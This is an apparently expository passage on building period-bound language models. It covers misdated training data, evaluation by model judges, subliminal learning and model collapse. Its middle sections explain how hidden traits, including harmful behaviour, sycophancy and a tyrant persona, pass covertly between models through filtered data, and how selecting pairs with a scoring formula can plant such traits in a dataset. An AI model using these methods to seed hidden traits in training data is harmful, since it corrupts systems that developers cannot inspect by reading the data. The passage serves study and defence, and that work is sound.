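Recall tests can miss much misdated text. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose training text was meant to stop at 1840. Most of the books had no date, so Liu first dated each one by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. A search for eight names and terms from after 1840 flagged 327 of 11,980 training files. Only one of Liu's tests of the resulting model exposed the problem. Given the emperors' reign names in order up to the one current in 1840, the model continued with the next one. After Liu redated the books, a search for a different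 set of terms still found at least four books that were probably from after 1840, and none of the model tests would have revealed them.

The historical projects also measure surprisal, which doesn't require the model to answer a question. For each event, Luo and colleagues gave the model a description with its date and calculated

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description and date})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

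Surprisal, measured here in bits per byte, is higher when the model finds the text harder to predict. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones, while a modern Llama model's surprisal stayed comparatively flat across the same centuries. The rise suggests that most of the corpus does predate the cutoff. But Liu trained one model on a corpus ending at 1840 and another on the same corpus plus 2.7% more text from later decades. The addition removed about half of the rise, and the two models' results differed only in the decades that the new records covered. Surprisal can therefore detect a sizeable body of later text about the same events, but not a few stray volumes.

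### How well the models answer, and who judged them

To compare general quality, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge replies from TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 to 376 AlpacaEval prompts that a model of the period could plausibly answer. The TypewriterLM version tuned on the smaller set won 46.5% of comparisons, and the version tuned on 287,860 pairs won 42.0%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the first result could be a tie, but the second version did worse than GPT-1900.

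The paper presents this as evidence that grounded answers can replace free modern ones. The result is encouraging, but TypewriterLM might have been expected to win, because it has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and its base model scored higher on school science questions (43.3% against 36.7%). Either the strict rule reduced its ability to answer, or GPT-4o-mini favoured replies learned from a modern model. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

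The style of a test affects such comparisons. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 everyday multiple-choice questions in older prose, for example turning cookies into biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A judge trained mostly on modern text may similarly be less accurate when assessing old-fashioned answers.

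Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during the second stage of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet scored the answers to new test prompts, but talkie had also been trained to produce answers that Claude Sonnet rates highly. The rise therefore reflects both better answers and a closer match to Claude's scoring.

Levine and colleagues report that a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of advice common on websites. The model was training on its own answers, which Claude only judged, so a student can pick up a modern habit from the judge's preferences as well as from modern prose in the answers. Levine and colleagues report neither a count of the lists nor a run with a different judge, so the size of the effect is unknown. They hope eventually to use historical models as the judges.

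The household procedure also has a judge, which filters the questions but doesn't score the student's prose. If it tends to keep questions whose passages read like step-by-step instructions, the student's training data will contain fewer of the manuals' rambling entries.

### What Chronologic adds

Chronologic, from September 2026, tests whether an answer fits its time and its speaker. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, including letters, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question specifies a context, because people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now. One asks for the view an Indian nationalist historian would have given in 1922 of how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A passage from an 1882 colonial commission is a wrong answer to this question, even though it is authentic.

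The researchers compare the probability of the real answer with that of several wrong ones when they have access to a model's probabilities. Levine and colleagues also trained a version of talkie on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation, which allows an unusually clean comparison between the two models.

| Base model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
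|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, text before 1931 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Its twin, modern web text | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

Each figure is the share of questions on which the model gave the real answer the highest probability. The difference comes from the pretraining text, since little else varied. After talkie was fine-tuned, its knowledge score fell from 44.0% to 25.1%. It may not have lost any knowledge, though, because its score for answering such questions in its own words rose slightly, from 20.3 to 22.6.

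Chronologic also scores answers that models write freely. Claude judges their substance, and two small classifiers judge their style. One classifier estimates the decade of the prose, and the other estimates whether a person wrote it.

| Model | Writing in context | Fit to the date | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 12.6 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| talkie, fine-tuned | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
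| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, tuned on period prose | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

The best modern models now imitate a given decade more closely than talkie does. A model pretrained on a century of old text doesn't learn to tell 1840 from 1920, while a strong modern model has been trained on text that describes the differences. Claude's role in this comparison is a reason for some caution about talkie's first column, since talkie's fine-tuning also used a Claude judge.

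Surprisingly, the base version of talkie scored about as low on authenticity as the fine-tuned one, although it had not yet been trained to converse using a modern model. Prose can evidently sound machine-written without being copied from a modern assistant, so if a detector labeled the household student's prose machine-written, that wouldn't prove that the generator had contaminated the student. Underwood and colleagues advise giving this score little weight because fine-tuning raises it easily.

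The tuned GPT-4.1 is the most similar case to the household student, which also starts from a modern model and trains on old prose. After tuning, GPT-4.1's style improved greatly, but its score for supplying missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9 and its knowledge score fell from 68.9 to 62.7.

### Modern values in old words

None of these tests measures modern values well, because opinions are harder to date than events. An answer about the Civil Rights Act doesn't belong in 1913, but some people in 1860 thought that a woman should visit whomever she pleased, and a model that agrees with them may have learned that view from their books. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that TypewriterLM may have absorbed later social values that their tests don't capture, because finding them would require someone to elicit and judge particular replies.

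Lexical grounding doesn't solve this either. The calling passage contains every word of this invented answer:

> A lady can call on a gentleman if she wishes.

The verifier would accept it, although it reverses the rule. A judge that compared it with the passage should detect the reversal, but a judge that checked only whether the question and answer fit together might score it higher than the original.

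Chronologic comes closer, because its wrong answers include views that the speaker wouldn't have held. Underwood and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which modern models exaggerate the differences between past and present. In the models' imitations of old novels, women are too pious and characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have. A builder who checks a student model only for modern attitudes would miss this exaggeration. Six human readers agreed on only two-thirds of a sample of paired answers, so even people who know the period can't settle every case.

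Underwood and colleagues suggest that a better way to study manners is to take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the stated date, country or genre. They add that no model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

A cruder version could still help with the household questions. The builder could take the base version of talkie, which is free to download, and tune one copy on etiquette questions that accept the rules and another on questions that treat them as unfair, with the same passages as answers. For 200 rules from manuals outside the training data, a person writes a reversal in period language. The builder then measures

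$$g = \log \pi(\text{rule} \mid x) - \log \pi(\text{reversal} \mid x)$$

for each copy, where $x$ is a plain question about the rule. Say the average of $g$ is 6 nats for the first copy and 4 for the second (invented figures). The rules are then about 400 times as probable as their reversals in the first copy but only 55 times in the second. The passages and the base model are the same, so the wording of the questions must have caused the difference, apart from random variation between runs.

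A small difference wouldn't show that the questions are uncontaminated, though. talkie was trained on few modern opinions and would have to learn them from the questions. The household student already learned those opinions in pretraining, and a question that hints at them may be enough to make it express them.

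## Traits passed on through data that looks unrelated

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from text that has no visible connection with it. A careful reader can find a question's hint at a modern opinion, but can't detect such a trait by reading the data. In most experiments, the student is trained to produce text the teacher wrote. The builder of the manuals' dataset avoids this by keeping the passages verbatim, but models still write the questions and rejected answers, and a judge decides which questions to keep.

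### The original experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard version:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571 and so on.
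3. A script discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, often about 10,000 of them, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Traits also passed through code and worked solutions to math problems. Teachers that Cloud and colleagues had fine-tuned to behave harmfully passed on this behavior through numbers too, even after numbers with negative associations were removed.

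Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026) quotes a comparison from the original paper in which data from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed on traits to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. This is evidence against the idea that the lists contain a code for owls that any model could read. Later studies have found some traits that pass between model families despite filtering, though Feng and colleagues note that faint traces of the trait in the text may explain this.

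### The theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\varepsilon\Delta$ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by $\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

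$$\langle \Delta,\; \eta\varepsilon J^\top J \Delta\rangle = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative for any input. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore moves it at least slightly towards the weights that gave the teacher its preference for owls, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

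For example, suppose a model has two weights. The first mainly controls the love of owls, the second mainly controls number lists, and the teacher's weights changed by $(1, 1)$. On one prompt, the output changes by 0.1 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output shifts by 1.1. The student's step is then proportional to $(0.11, 1.1)$. The number weight moves most, but the owl weight also moves a little in the teacher's direction.

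The student could match the teacher on that single prompt almost entirely by changing its number weight. On a second prompt, the output responds by −0.1 to the owl weight and by 1 to the number weight, so the teacher's output shifts by 0.9. Only the change $(1, 1)$ fits both prompts. Varied examples can therefore identify the teacher's whole change, including the part that has little to do with numbers, but they do so poorly when the data is noisy. If the first shift looks like 1.15 instead of 1.1, the best estimate is off by 0.025 for the number weight and by 0.25 for the owl weight.

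The theorem covers one small training step towards the teacher's exact outputs. In practice, student models take thousands of steps on sampled text, and a teacher given a system prompt keeps its original weights, so the proof applies to the usual experiment only by analogy.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary English, which is closer to household advice than lists of numbers are. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love one animal and had it paraphrase sentences written by Claude. Claude had written 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes, and 1,000 insulting each of two animals, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing."

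GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95. For the unrelated sentences, they also removed any paraphrase containing words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. They fine-tuned a control copy on paraphrases of the same sentences from a teacher with no system prompt. The table gives the percentage-point difference in how often the two copies named the animal as their favourite.

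| Animal the teacher loved | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The student model came to prefer dolphins about as strongly after training on insults to dolphins as after training on sentences about microscopes. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted, and it flagged softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of cases. No person checked a full sample, but unless both judges missed the same small changes in meaning, the wording of the paraphrases must have caused most of the effect.

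The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the result for owls could be due to chance. The same model was both teacher and student throughout. The significance tests account for variation between the 50 questions but not between training runs, which can vary a good deal. The insults did little to make the student dislike dolphins, since the control copy trained on them liked dolphins no less than before.

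This experiment is the closest to having a model rewrite the passages from the manuals. A rewriter that shares the student's base model could pass its traits to the student through the chosen answers, even if every rewrite were accurate.

### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Another study from 2026 questions how general the effect is. Many builders fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small addition to each weight matrix:

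$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Full fine-tuning changes 16 million numbers in a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, while an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on number lists using LoRA adapters of many ranks. The trait transferred best at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weakened at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning.

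The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used one of three system prompts to train each student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then tested the student with all three prompts. The table shows how often the rank-32 students named wolves.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
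|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the student trained with the matching prompt named wolves most often, and the other two named them about equally often. When the researchers switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect disappeared. Training had apparently tied the trait to words that appeared in every training example.

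Feng and colleagues have since overturned the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but with the scaling they used, low ranks need higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, the trait transferred strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning.

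The extra examples had to be new. The higher ranks ended up lower after 40 passes over 10,000 lists than after two passes over 25,800. Similarly, in the two-weight model, another prompt narrows down the answer only if it differs from the first.

Subliminal learning is therefore not just an artifact of LoRA, although it is much easier to produce with LoRA and a small dataset, which is what someone with 15,000 questions and one graphics card would probably use. The finding that it depends on the prompt still holds, because Feng and colleagues trained and tested with the same default prompt. This dependence gives the builder little protection, since most people would use the student with the system prompt it was trained on.

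The paraphrase study doesn't settle the matter, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. It's therefore unclear whether the dolphin result comes from an adapter of some favourable rank.

### Work on the mechanism

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's internal activations to make the model behave in a certain way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on data from teachers steered this way always learned the teacher's vector, even when they never showed the trait in their answers. If a student doesn't show the trait when tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it learned nothing from the teacher.

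*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) also uses steered teachers and treats learning the vector as a noisy inverse problem. As in the two-weight example, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the part of the change that matters. This would explain why most demonstrations need tens of thousands of examples.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the trait is a simple change that fits all the examples at once. A student with a large adapter and little data can memorise the lists one by one, but a very small adapter can fit them only by learning something they share. In support of this, penalising large weights in a rank-256 adapter made it acquire the trait about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 adapter did, or more strongly. Limiting how much training could change the model therefore let in more of the unwanted trait in these experiments. Their evidence on more complex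 traits, which may need larger adapters, is only preliminary.

The student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much the probability of each of 30 possible answers rose after training. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and training condition, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. If a generator disapproved of keeping servants, testing the student only on servants might miss a larger change in its views on, say, marriage.

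### Selecting pairs that already exist

A model can also pass on a trait without writing any of the text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, took an ordinary preference dataset and selected pairs from it with a method they call logit-linear selection. For a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait, each pair gets the score

$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

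where $\pi$ is the probability under the model doing the selecting, $x$ is the question, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. The score measures how much the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for the chosen answer.

Take the ink pair and the prompt "You love owls", with invented log-probabilities:

| Answer | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
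| Passage | −210.0 | −208.2 | +1.8 |
| Weak model's answer | −120.0 | −119.7 | +0.3 |

The score is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. Only the changes count, so it doesn't matter that the passage is less probable than the weak model's answer in both columns. In practice the score is also divided by the combined length of the answers. If they total 180 tokens, the result is about 0.008 per token. Nobody reading the pair could see why it scores above zero, since neither answer has anything to do with owls.

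The method adds up many such small effects. Aden-Ali and colleagues treat each pair as a direction in a space of perhaps 10,000 dimensions, and the trait as another direction in that space. Suppose each selected pair has length 1, with a component of 0.02 along the trait's direction and the rest random. After 100 pairs, the components along the trait's direction add up to 2 and the random parts to about 10, so the random parts outweigh the trait. After 25,000 pairs, the totals are 500 for the trait and only about 158 for the random parts. In an unselected dataset, pairs that lean towards owls and pairs that lean away would mostly cancel.

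Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, describes the tests in the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. OLMo 2 7B scored the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. The team kept the highest-scoring tenth, removed every pair directly related to the trait, and trained student models on the rest. One student, asked to explain budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. Among students trained on other selections, some replied in a foreign language after training only on English text, and others took on a tyrant's persona.

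These effects carried over to students from other model families, unlike most effects seen with number lists. A later study, described below, found the same with selections of 25,000 pairs from a pool of 740,000. It trained five students from several developers, and in all of them the selected pairs increased sycophancy or harmful behaviour more than random pairs did.

The strength of the effect depends on the training here as well. With one of their datasets, Feng and colleagues found that raising DPO's $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 made the trait stronger, while at 0.02 the students barely acquired it. A higher $\beta$ holds the student closer to its starting point, which again helped the trait transfer.

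Selection doesn't work on every dataset. Blank and colleagues used it to find the pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B most likely to make a student give in to objections. Training on the 25,000 best-scoring pairs raised the rate of giving in by less than 3 points over training on random pairs, though the method worked on Tulu 2.5. Blank and colleagues think the Qwen pairs all carry a little of the same signal, which leaves little for selection to add.

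### Filtering by a judge

A judge that filters questions also selects data, and it has traits of its own, even without a system prompt about owls or a step that computes $w$. If it slightly favours questions and passages to which a model with those traits would assign higher probability, the dataset will lean towards those traits. The judge that filtered TypewriterLM's pairs could have had this effect.

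The lean is probably much weaker than in the selection experiments. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top tenth raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations. The checks on the manuals' questions kept 15,000 of 27,000. Even if one judge had made all those cuts, and its ratings correlated at 0.1 (an invented figure) with the score for some trait, the average would rise by only 0.07 standard deviations, about a twenty-fifth as much. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect selection to work less well on plain questions and answers than on preference pairs, because the examples are less diverse.

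In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass on a trait. Their student models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers. The judge was the student's base model, with a preference for one animal added by a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Reinforcement learning then trained the student to write high-scoring lists more often, using the judge's scores but no text from the judge.

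In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small. A shift of the size that Kim and Choi give as an example raises the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 7%, and the animals that students actually named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family.

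In reinforcement learning, the judge gives detailed scores to thousands of fresh samples, while a filter gives each question a single pass or fail, so a filter has less opportunity to transmit the judge's traits. The result is still a reason to choose a judge from a different model family than either the student or the generator.

### SALVE, which turns the hidden trait into text

Since people can't read the trait in the data, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, had a model describe it. Their method, SALVE, looks for the system prompt that makes the dataset most probable. In theory, if a teacher wrote the data under some prompt, no other prompt fits the data as well. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search:

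1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the words of the system prompt would go and trains them on the dataset, while the model itself stays frozen.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which the model does in ordinary words.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it tries 16 continuations of each of the four best prompts so far, measures how well each predicts 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

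On number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 prompts SALVE recovered named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven methods that don't have the model put the vectors into words never named the animal, while an earlier method that does named it in 17 of 20 cases.

The prompts SALVE recovered often named the animal even when the usual training on the same data had barely changed Llama 3 students. These students did acquire the trait when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to their system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. A dataset that seems harmless with one training method may therefore pass on a trait with another.

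They tested preference data in the later study of selected pairs mentioned above. For almost every student, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another model could usually identify the trait. Prompts recovered from random pairs were nearly always generic.

The recovered text can contain invented material, such as a digression about being judgmental about carbs in one prompt from the sycophancy data. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a trait, and they warn that a single prompt may describe only a dataset's most obvious effects. With the manuals, the most obvious effect would be the old-fashioned voice, so SALVE would probably return something like "You are a Victorian housekeeper" and miss a slight bias in the data.

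A builder could try to get around this by running SALVE on the questions alone, with the passage as the input and the question as the output. If the generator is an open-weight model, the builder can also use it for the search. The recovered prompt should then resemble the builder's instructions, and anything extra, such as sympathy for servants, would be worth investigating. Hu and colleagues didn't test this use.

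### What follows for the questions

None of the experiments above tests the manuals' case, in which a student trains on human answers to questions from a model with a hidden trait. The theorem gives some reassurance, because it concerns a student that imitates the teacher's outputs. Here the builder masks the questions, so the student imitates only the passages. The builder should check that the training software gives the question's tokens zero weight, because even a small weight would train the student to imitate the generator.

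A trait could still get through in the wording of the questions, because the probability of a passage depends on the question before it. An owl-loving generator may tend to choose wordings that lead an owl-loving model to assign the passage a very slightly higher probability. If thousands of questions share this bias, the effect could add up, as it does in the selection experiments.

The builder can test this in the most favourable conditions for transfer:

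- One open model serves as both generator and student.
- It writes one set of questions with a system prompt to love owls and another without it, and a script removes every question that mentions an animal.
- Two copies of the model train on the two sets, with the same passages and a low-rank adapter.
- Both copies answer 50 questions about their favourite animal, and some everyday questions in which an owl might turn up uninvited.

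The builder should repeat the whole test with several newly generated sets, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training. If the two copies don't differ even in this test, a generator from another family is unlikely to pass on much through masked questions.

### What follows for the rejected answers

DPO trains the student on the weak model's text by pushing the student away from it. The average gradient over the student's own samples is zero, so rejecting them pushes the student in no particular direction at the start of DPO. If the weak model is a copy of the student with a small change $\varepsilon\Delta$, the average gradient over its samples points towards that change, by the same reasoning as in the theorem, so rejecting them pushes the student the other way. For example, if the change were a preference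 for owls, DPO would, if anything, make the student favour owls less.

The closest evidence comes from Blank and colleagues' test with reversed labels, in which rejecting the more compliant Qwen model's answers almost stopped the student from giving in to objections. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so most of DPO's increase came from the contrast between the two models' answers.

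Filtering didn't remove the effect. The researchers ranked the pairs by how much each contributed to the behaviour and removed the top 60,000, but the student still gave in as often as before. The student needed at least 75,000 pairs to acquire the behaviour in full, so the manuals' student, with 15,000, would probably acquire less of any such trait.

In that study, models wrote both answers, but here the chosen answers come from the manuals. No one has measured how often the manuals' Victorian authors give in to objections, so the builder can't use a ratio of rates to predict the direction of the effect. The obvious difference in style between the chosen and rejected answers may also keep the student from learning much about hidden traits, and matching the answers in length and style could remove that protection.

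The same study gives some support for using several weak models. Pairs that a judge picked from a pool of 23 models raised the student's rate less than half as much as the full dataset did.

### A generator from the student's own family

The evidence for subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. A large Qwen model used as the generator and a small one used as the student can't do so, because they differ in size. Models from the same family may still have similar training data and internal representations, so combining them calls for caution, though it is less risky than using models with the same base.

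The choice of model matters most when the model rewrites passages, because the student learns to write that model's text. This includes repairing scanning errors, although a repaired passage contains only a few of the model's words. A weak model's text enters the loss with the opposite sign. According to earlier work that Kim and Choi cite, a judge's traits can reach a student through its preference labels. They can also reach the student through the judge's scores, though the shifts Kim and Choi measured were small. The risk from a model that generates masked questions is speculative.

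If a model from the student's own family writes clearly better questions in a blind trial, the builder can reasonably use it to write the questions. A model from another family is safer for any text that will become part of a chosen answer, even if its repairs need a little more checking.

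## Repeated training on model output

The previous sections describe a single round, in which models write the questions and rejected answers and one student trains on them. A builder could then have that student write the questions for a second student, perhaps because a commercial generator's terms forbid using it for this purpose. Errors from each round would carry over into the next, and later models can get worse. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*, though they disagree about what counts as collapse.

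### Fitting a normal distribution over and over

The simplest case involves no language at all. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, then fit a new normal distribution to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Draw 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and so on. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each fit comes out a little too narrow on average. With $n$ numbers per round and $v_t$ the variance after round $t$,

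$$\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\mathbb{E}[v_t]$$

With 100 numbers, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round and is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original after 100 rounds. Extreme values disappear fastest. In the first distribution, 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre. With 37% of the variance and the same centre, only about 0.1% would lie that far out.

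Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance across runs at its original value but doesn't stop the collapse. The average stays there because the variance grows greatly in a few runs, while a typical run still ends with about 36% of the original variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 under this corrected fit.

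Larger samples slow the shrinking. With 15,000 numbers a round, the expected variance would fall by less than 1% in 100 rounds. But a large sample can still lose the rarest items. If one question in 15,000 is about mourning dress, a random draw of 15,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a process that only copies frequencies can't bring it back.

### The language-model experiment

Besides sampling, errors can also come from a model's inability to represent the data exactly or from training that doesn't find the best fit. To study these errors together, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) from 115 to 34. The tuned model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the training text. The next model was trained on those continuations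 and generated its own, and so on.

Models trained only on the previous generation's output still learned part of the task but performed worse. The paper reports the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the starting perplexity of 34. When each round also included a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the model trained on real text wrote about architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Repetition alone doesn't explain the decline, because penalising repeated phrases roughly doubled the perplexity.

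Some features of the experiment made a decline likely. The model was tiny, and it generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so drops rarer wording even in a single round. In the main run, each new generation also trained only on text from the previous one.

### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the training data after each round with adding to it. Models with 9 to 125 million parameters were trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the stories they generated either replaced the existing ones or were added to them. Error on held-out stories rose each round when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly,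 with an equally large set of only new stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the first dataset, not of keeping human-written text.

Their proof uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. Each round adds $T$ examples, and each label has random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds the expected errors are

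$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When data accumulates, the examples from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the dataset when they arrive, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms stays finite. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

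| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a steadily larger set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

A model can lose detail even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on a growing set of face pictures, the models kept broad differences such as gender but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

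### Harm from a small share of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: as little as 1% of model-written data can cause collapse. They also study linear regression, but their model-written examples come from a source with a fixed error, which doesn't average out. If these examples make up a share $p$ of $n$ in total, and $c^2$ measures how far their source is from the truth, the test error is roughly

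$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at $p^2c^2$. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse.

The floor can be very low. With $d = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c^2 = 1$, a share of 1% gives a floor of 0.0001, and ordinary sampling error is larger than that until the dataset passes a million examples. At a share of 50% the floor is 0.25, and sampling error falls below it after about 400 examples.

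By the same formula, model-written data can also help when human data is scarce. With 1,000 human examples alone, the error is about 0.10. Adding 1,000 model-written ones lowers it to about 0.075 if $c^2$ is 0.1, but raises it to 0.30 if $c^2$ is 1.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on a mix of children's stories and versions of them generated by another GPT-2 model. Moderate shares of generated versions slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but they didn't observe this directly in their runs.

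### Why these results agree

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over many rounds, and Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. The error can stay bounded without continuing to fall. In the regression example, the error after 100 rounds of accumulation is 1.63 times the first model's, so the 99 rounds of added data did no catastrophic harm but didn't help. The same number of real examples would have cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's.

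| Work | What happens to the original data | Error in the model-written data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded, or 10% kept | Random and systematic | Later models get worse |
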